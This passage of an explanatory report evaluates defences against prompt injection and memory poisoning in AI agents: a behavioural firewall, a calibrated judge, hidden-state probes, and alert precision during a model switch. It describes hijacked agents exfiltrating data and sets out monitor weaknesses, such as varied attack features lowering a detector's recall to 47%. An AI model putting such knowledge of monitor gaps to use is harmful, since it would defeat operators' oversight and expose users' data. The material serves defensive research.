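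In the email example, normal sessions search for a file, read it and send a summary. The hijacked agent searches again after reading the contract. If no harmless session did that, the firewall blocks the second search and the agent never finds the customer list.

Dang tested the firewall on Agent Security Bench, with 1,000 attempts for each of five types of attack in every scenario. In three structured workflows, such as customer service, the firewall cut the attack success rate from 79.0% to 2.2%. With the firewall, the rate was 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent. These two agents' normal sequences vary more, so an attacker has more permitted paths.

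The firewall made 2.0% of harmless tasks fail by blocking a call they needed. If 1% of sessions are attacks, that is about two failed tasks for every attempted attack. Dang held out 100 harmless sessions to measure false positives, and two failures in 100 would be compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 7%.

A new model may behave in ways the automaton does not allow. Dang builds the automaton for one deployment and warns that the firewall will block legitimate behaviour if nobody updates it after a change to the tools, the prompt or the agent's training. According to Abbasi and colleagues' audit, Dang tested replacing 20% of the tools, but not changing the model.

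In Leong's harmless sessions, GPT-4.1 never read its memory before sending an email, so an automaton built from GPT-4.1's sessions would not permit an email straight after a memory read. It would probably block most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmless sessions on the same task. Adding harmless sessions from several models would let more of them through, but would also give attackers more permitted paths.

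The operator therefore needs many sessions from the new model, and they must be free of attacks, or the firewall will learn to permit those attacks. Suppose the model does something unusual but legitimate in 1% of its sessions. In 400 sessions, there is a 24% chance that this behavior occurs fewer than three times and the firewall deletes it. With 100 sessions, the chance is 92%. Dang's remedy is to have a person review blocked calls and add the legitimate ones to the automaton overnight.

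*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a related defence that also records where each argument came from: the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. This could make it less sensitive to a model's habits, because an attacker's address comes from untrusted text whichever model copies it. But the defence also compares calls with known legitimate runs, so it may still depend on those habits. Abbasi and colleagues list two changes for its evaluation, new user tasks and a different style of prompt, and neither involves changing the model.

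### Calibrating a judge on clean data

Harmless data can also support a mathematical guarantee. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) presents a defence against coordinated memory poisoning, in which at least two of the entries that an agent retrieves from memory come from an attacker. The paper describes a bound on the false-positive rate that still holds when the language model that the defence uses as a judge (its "backbone") changes.

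The defence first uses a structural detector to flag suspicious batches of retrieved entries without a language model. The detector checks whether the entries share writers, were written close together in time, or carry the same context tag. For the remaining batches, the judge then estimates the probability that each entry is malicious, and the highest probability in a batch becomes its score M.

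To set the judge's threshold τ̂, the team scores N batches known to be clean and picks a value that few of them exceed. This method is called split-conformal calibration. For a new clean batch, it guarantees that

P(M > τ̂) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1).

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is about 8.2%.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability: the new batch and the calibration batches must behave like draws from the same source, so that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. This assumption fails if one judge model scored the calibration batches and another scores the new batch. The guarantee holds after a change of judge only if the team sets a new threshold using clean batches scored by the new judge. A new agent model could also break the assumption by writing different kinds of notes to memory.

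A low false-positive rate is also no sign that the judge works, as results with four judge models show.

| Judge model | Recall of the judge alone | Recall of the whole defence | False-positive rate of the whole defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 99% | 12.2% |

Mistral gave even clean entries a probability near 1, so calibration raised the threshold to 1. The judge then flagged nothing, which satisfies the bound but detects no attacks.

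The average false-positive rate was 9.6%, although Deshmukh and Das state in their abstract that the whole defence stays within the 8.2% bound. The bound probably applies only to the judge. The structural detector has its own threshold, which about 5% of clean batches exceed, so a limit for both parts together would be nearer 13%. The Mistral result is consistent with this, because the judge flagged nothing and so can't have caused any of the 6.4% false-positive rate.

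The rate was above 10% in 23 of 48 combinations of judge, retrieval method and dataset. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the bound holds on average, not for each combination. They recommend at least 200 clean batches, which would lower the bound to 5.5%.

On its own, the structural detector reached 99% recall with all four models. It has the advantage of not depending on the language model, but the attacks in the test had exactly the features it checks for. When attackers varied the writers, times and tags together, recall dropped to 47%.

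### Reading the model's internal state

An operator who runs an open-weight model can look inside it. Dong and colleagues did this in August 2026 with eight models, from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. After a tool returns a result, and before the model writes anything, each layer of the network represents the conversation as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state h. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

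z = w · h + b.

A high z means that the newest tool result probably contains an injection.

The eight training settings combined two groups of tasks (office work and team chat), two attack wordings and two sets of agent instructions. The 16 strict test settings used banking and travel tasks, the other four attack wordings and the other two sets of instructions. For GLM-5.2, this gave 25,271 training examples and 22,691 strict test examples. The AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 mentioned earlier show that a probe can still work when the tasks, attacks and instructions are all new.

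Dong and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, so their results don't show that a probe can be moved to another model. Probe weights learned on one model would mean nothing in another, where the hidden state may not even have the same length. The best layer to probe also varied, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2.

Refitting takes fairly little data and labelling work, however. With 256 training examples, a probe for Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.909 on the strict set. A team that plants the injections itself knows which tool results contain them, so it can label the examples automatically.

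One experiment kept the probe fixed while the agent changed. Dong and colleagues fed other models' strict test sessions to Qwen3-8B as text and applied Qwen3-8B's own probe. That probe did about as well as each model's own. A small open model could therefore monitor a closed one whose hidden states the operator cannot access. This is encouraging for transfer to new agent models, but the probe looks for injected text in a tool result, which the agent didn't write. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about detectors that rely on the agent's behaviour.

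An agent can read an injection in a tool result without being hijacked. Among sessions in which the model read an injection, the attack succeeded in 24.1% for Qwen3-8B but only 0.4% for GLM-5.2. Nearly every correct alert on GLM-5.2 would therefore be about an attack that failed. Qwen3-8B probes trained to predict whether the attack succeeded had an AUROC between 0.825 and 0.891 on the held-out sets.

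Alerts about failed attacks matter less if the response to them does little to disrupt the agent's work. Dong and colleagues used the probe to add a short warning to the model's reasoning whenever the estimated probability of an injection exceeded 0.5. On eight difficult settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 44.0% to 7.0% for GPT-OSS 20B. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed rose from 65.6% to 69.1% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 70.6% to 66.8% for GPT-OSS 20B.

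### Collecting labelled attacks

The operator needs labelled attacks on the new model to measure recall or to fix a poor ranking by retraining. Sanna's pooled and model-aware detectors also needed labelled attacks on every model to get their good results.

Successful attacks can be much harder to collect than injections. GLM-5.2 was hijacked in 0.4% of the sessions in which it read an injection, so collecting 100 hijacked sessions would take about 25,000 such sessions. A behavioural detector is therefore hardest to retrain on the models that resist attacks best, though their operators also have fewer hijackings to catch.

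### Would the alerts be usable?

Suppose a detector does carry over to the new model and catches 98% of attacks, as Leong's did. The table shows its precision at three false-positive rates, calculated with the formula from the first section. Leong measured a false-positive rate of 24.7% when checking memory was optional in the harmless task and 57.6% when the instructions required it. The last row applies if the agent always checks its memory before sending.

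| False-positive rate | Precision if 0.1% of sessions are attacks | If 1% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.7% | 0.40% | 3.85% | 30.6% |
| 57.6% | 0.17% | 1.69% | 15.9% |
| 100% | 0.10% | 0.98% | 9.8% |

Even in the best case, if 1% of sessions were attacks, 10,000 sessions would produce 98 real alerts and about 2,445 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1%.

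Raising an alert only when an email goes outside the organisation still causes false alarms when the agent has a legitimate reason to write to outsiders. Leong's first set of harmless sessions produced no false alarms under this filter, but only because every email went to the agent's own team. Leong then ran 200 harmless sessions in which the agent had to write to a client, supplier or auditor, and it sent the email in 129 of them. A filter based on the recipient alone flagged all 129. Combined with the memory rule, it still flagged 58 (45%).

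The combined filter's usefulness depends on how often agents email outsiders. If they do so in a fifth of harmless sessions, the filter flags about 9% of harmless sessions, and its precision is about 10% at a 1% attack rate. If they do so in every session, precision falls to about 2% at the same attack rate. The 45% is the share of legitimate external emails that the agent sent after reading its memory, so it also depends on the model. If a model always read its memory first, the filter would flag every legitimate external email.

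Leong no longer recommends using the memory rule as a first stage before a check of the recipient. Checking the email's content or purpose might work better, but Leong did not test this.

### Switching models in stages

The evidence supports introducing a transferred detector gradually. At first, it should score the new model's sessions without blocking anything or alerting analysts. The detector offers no protection during this stage, so the old model should keep handling the most sensitive tasks.

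Meanwhile, the operator collects sessions from the new model and has people confirm that a sample of them is harmless, including some that resemble attacks. By the Wilson formula from the previous section, the operator needs about 381 harmless sessions with no false alerts to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%. The operator also plants attacks in a test environment with the same tools to measure recall. With 100 successful attacks, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

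If the detector still ranks these attacks above harmless sessions, the operator can set a new threshold. Analysts who can review 50 false alerts a day from 10,000 sessions need a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. The operator sets the threshold for that rate, checks it on harmless sessions not used to set it, and measures how many of the planted attacks the detector catches. If it catches too few, the detector needs retraining.

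At first, the detector should only alert analysts, not block anything. Leong advises against using the memory rule alone to block actions, because it would stop a lot of legitimate work. The operator should repeat the measurements whenever the provider updates the model, since a model's behavior can change even when its name stays the same.
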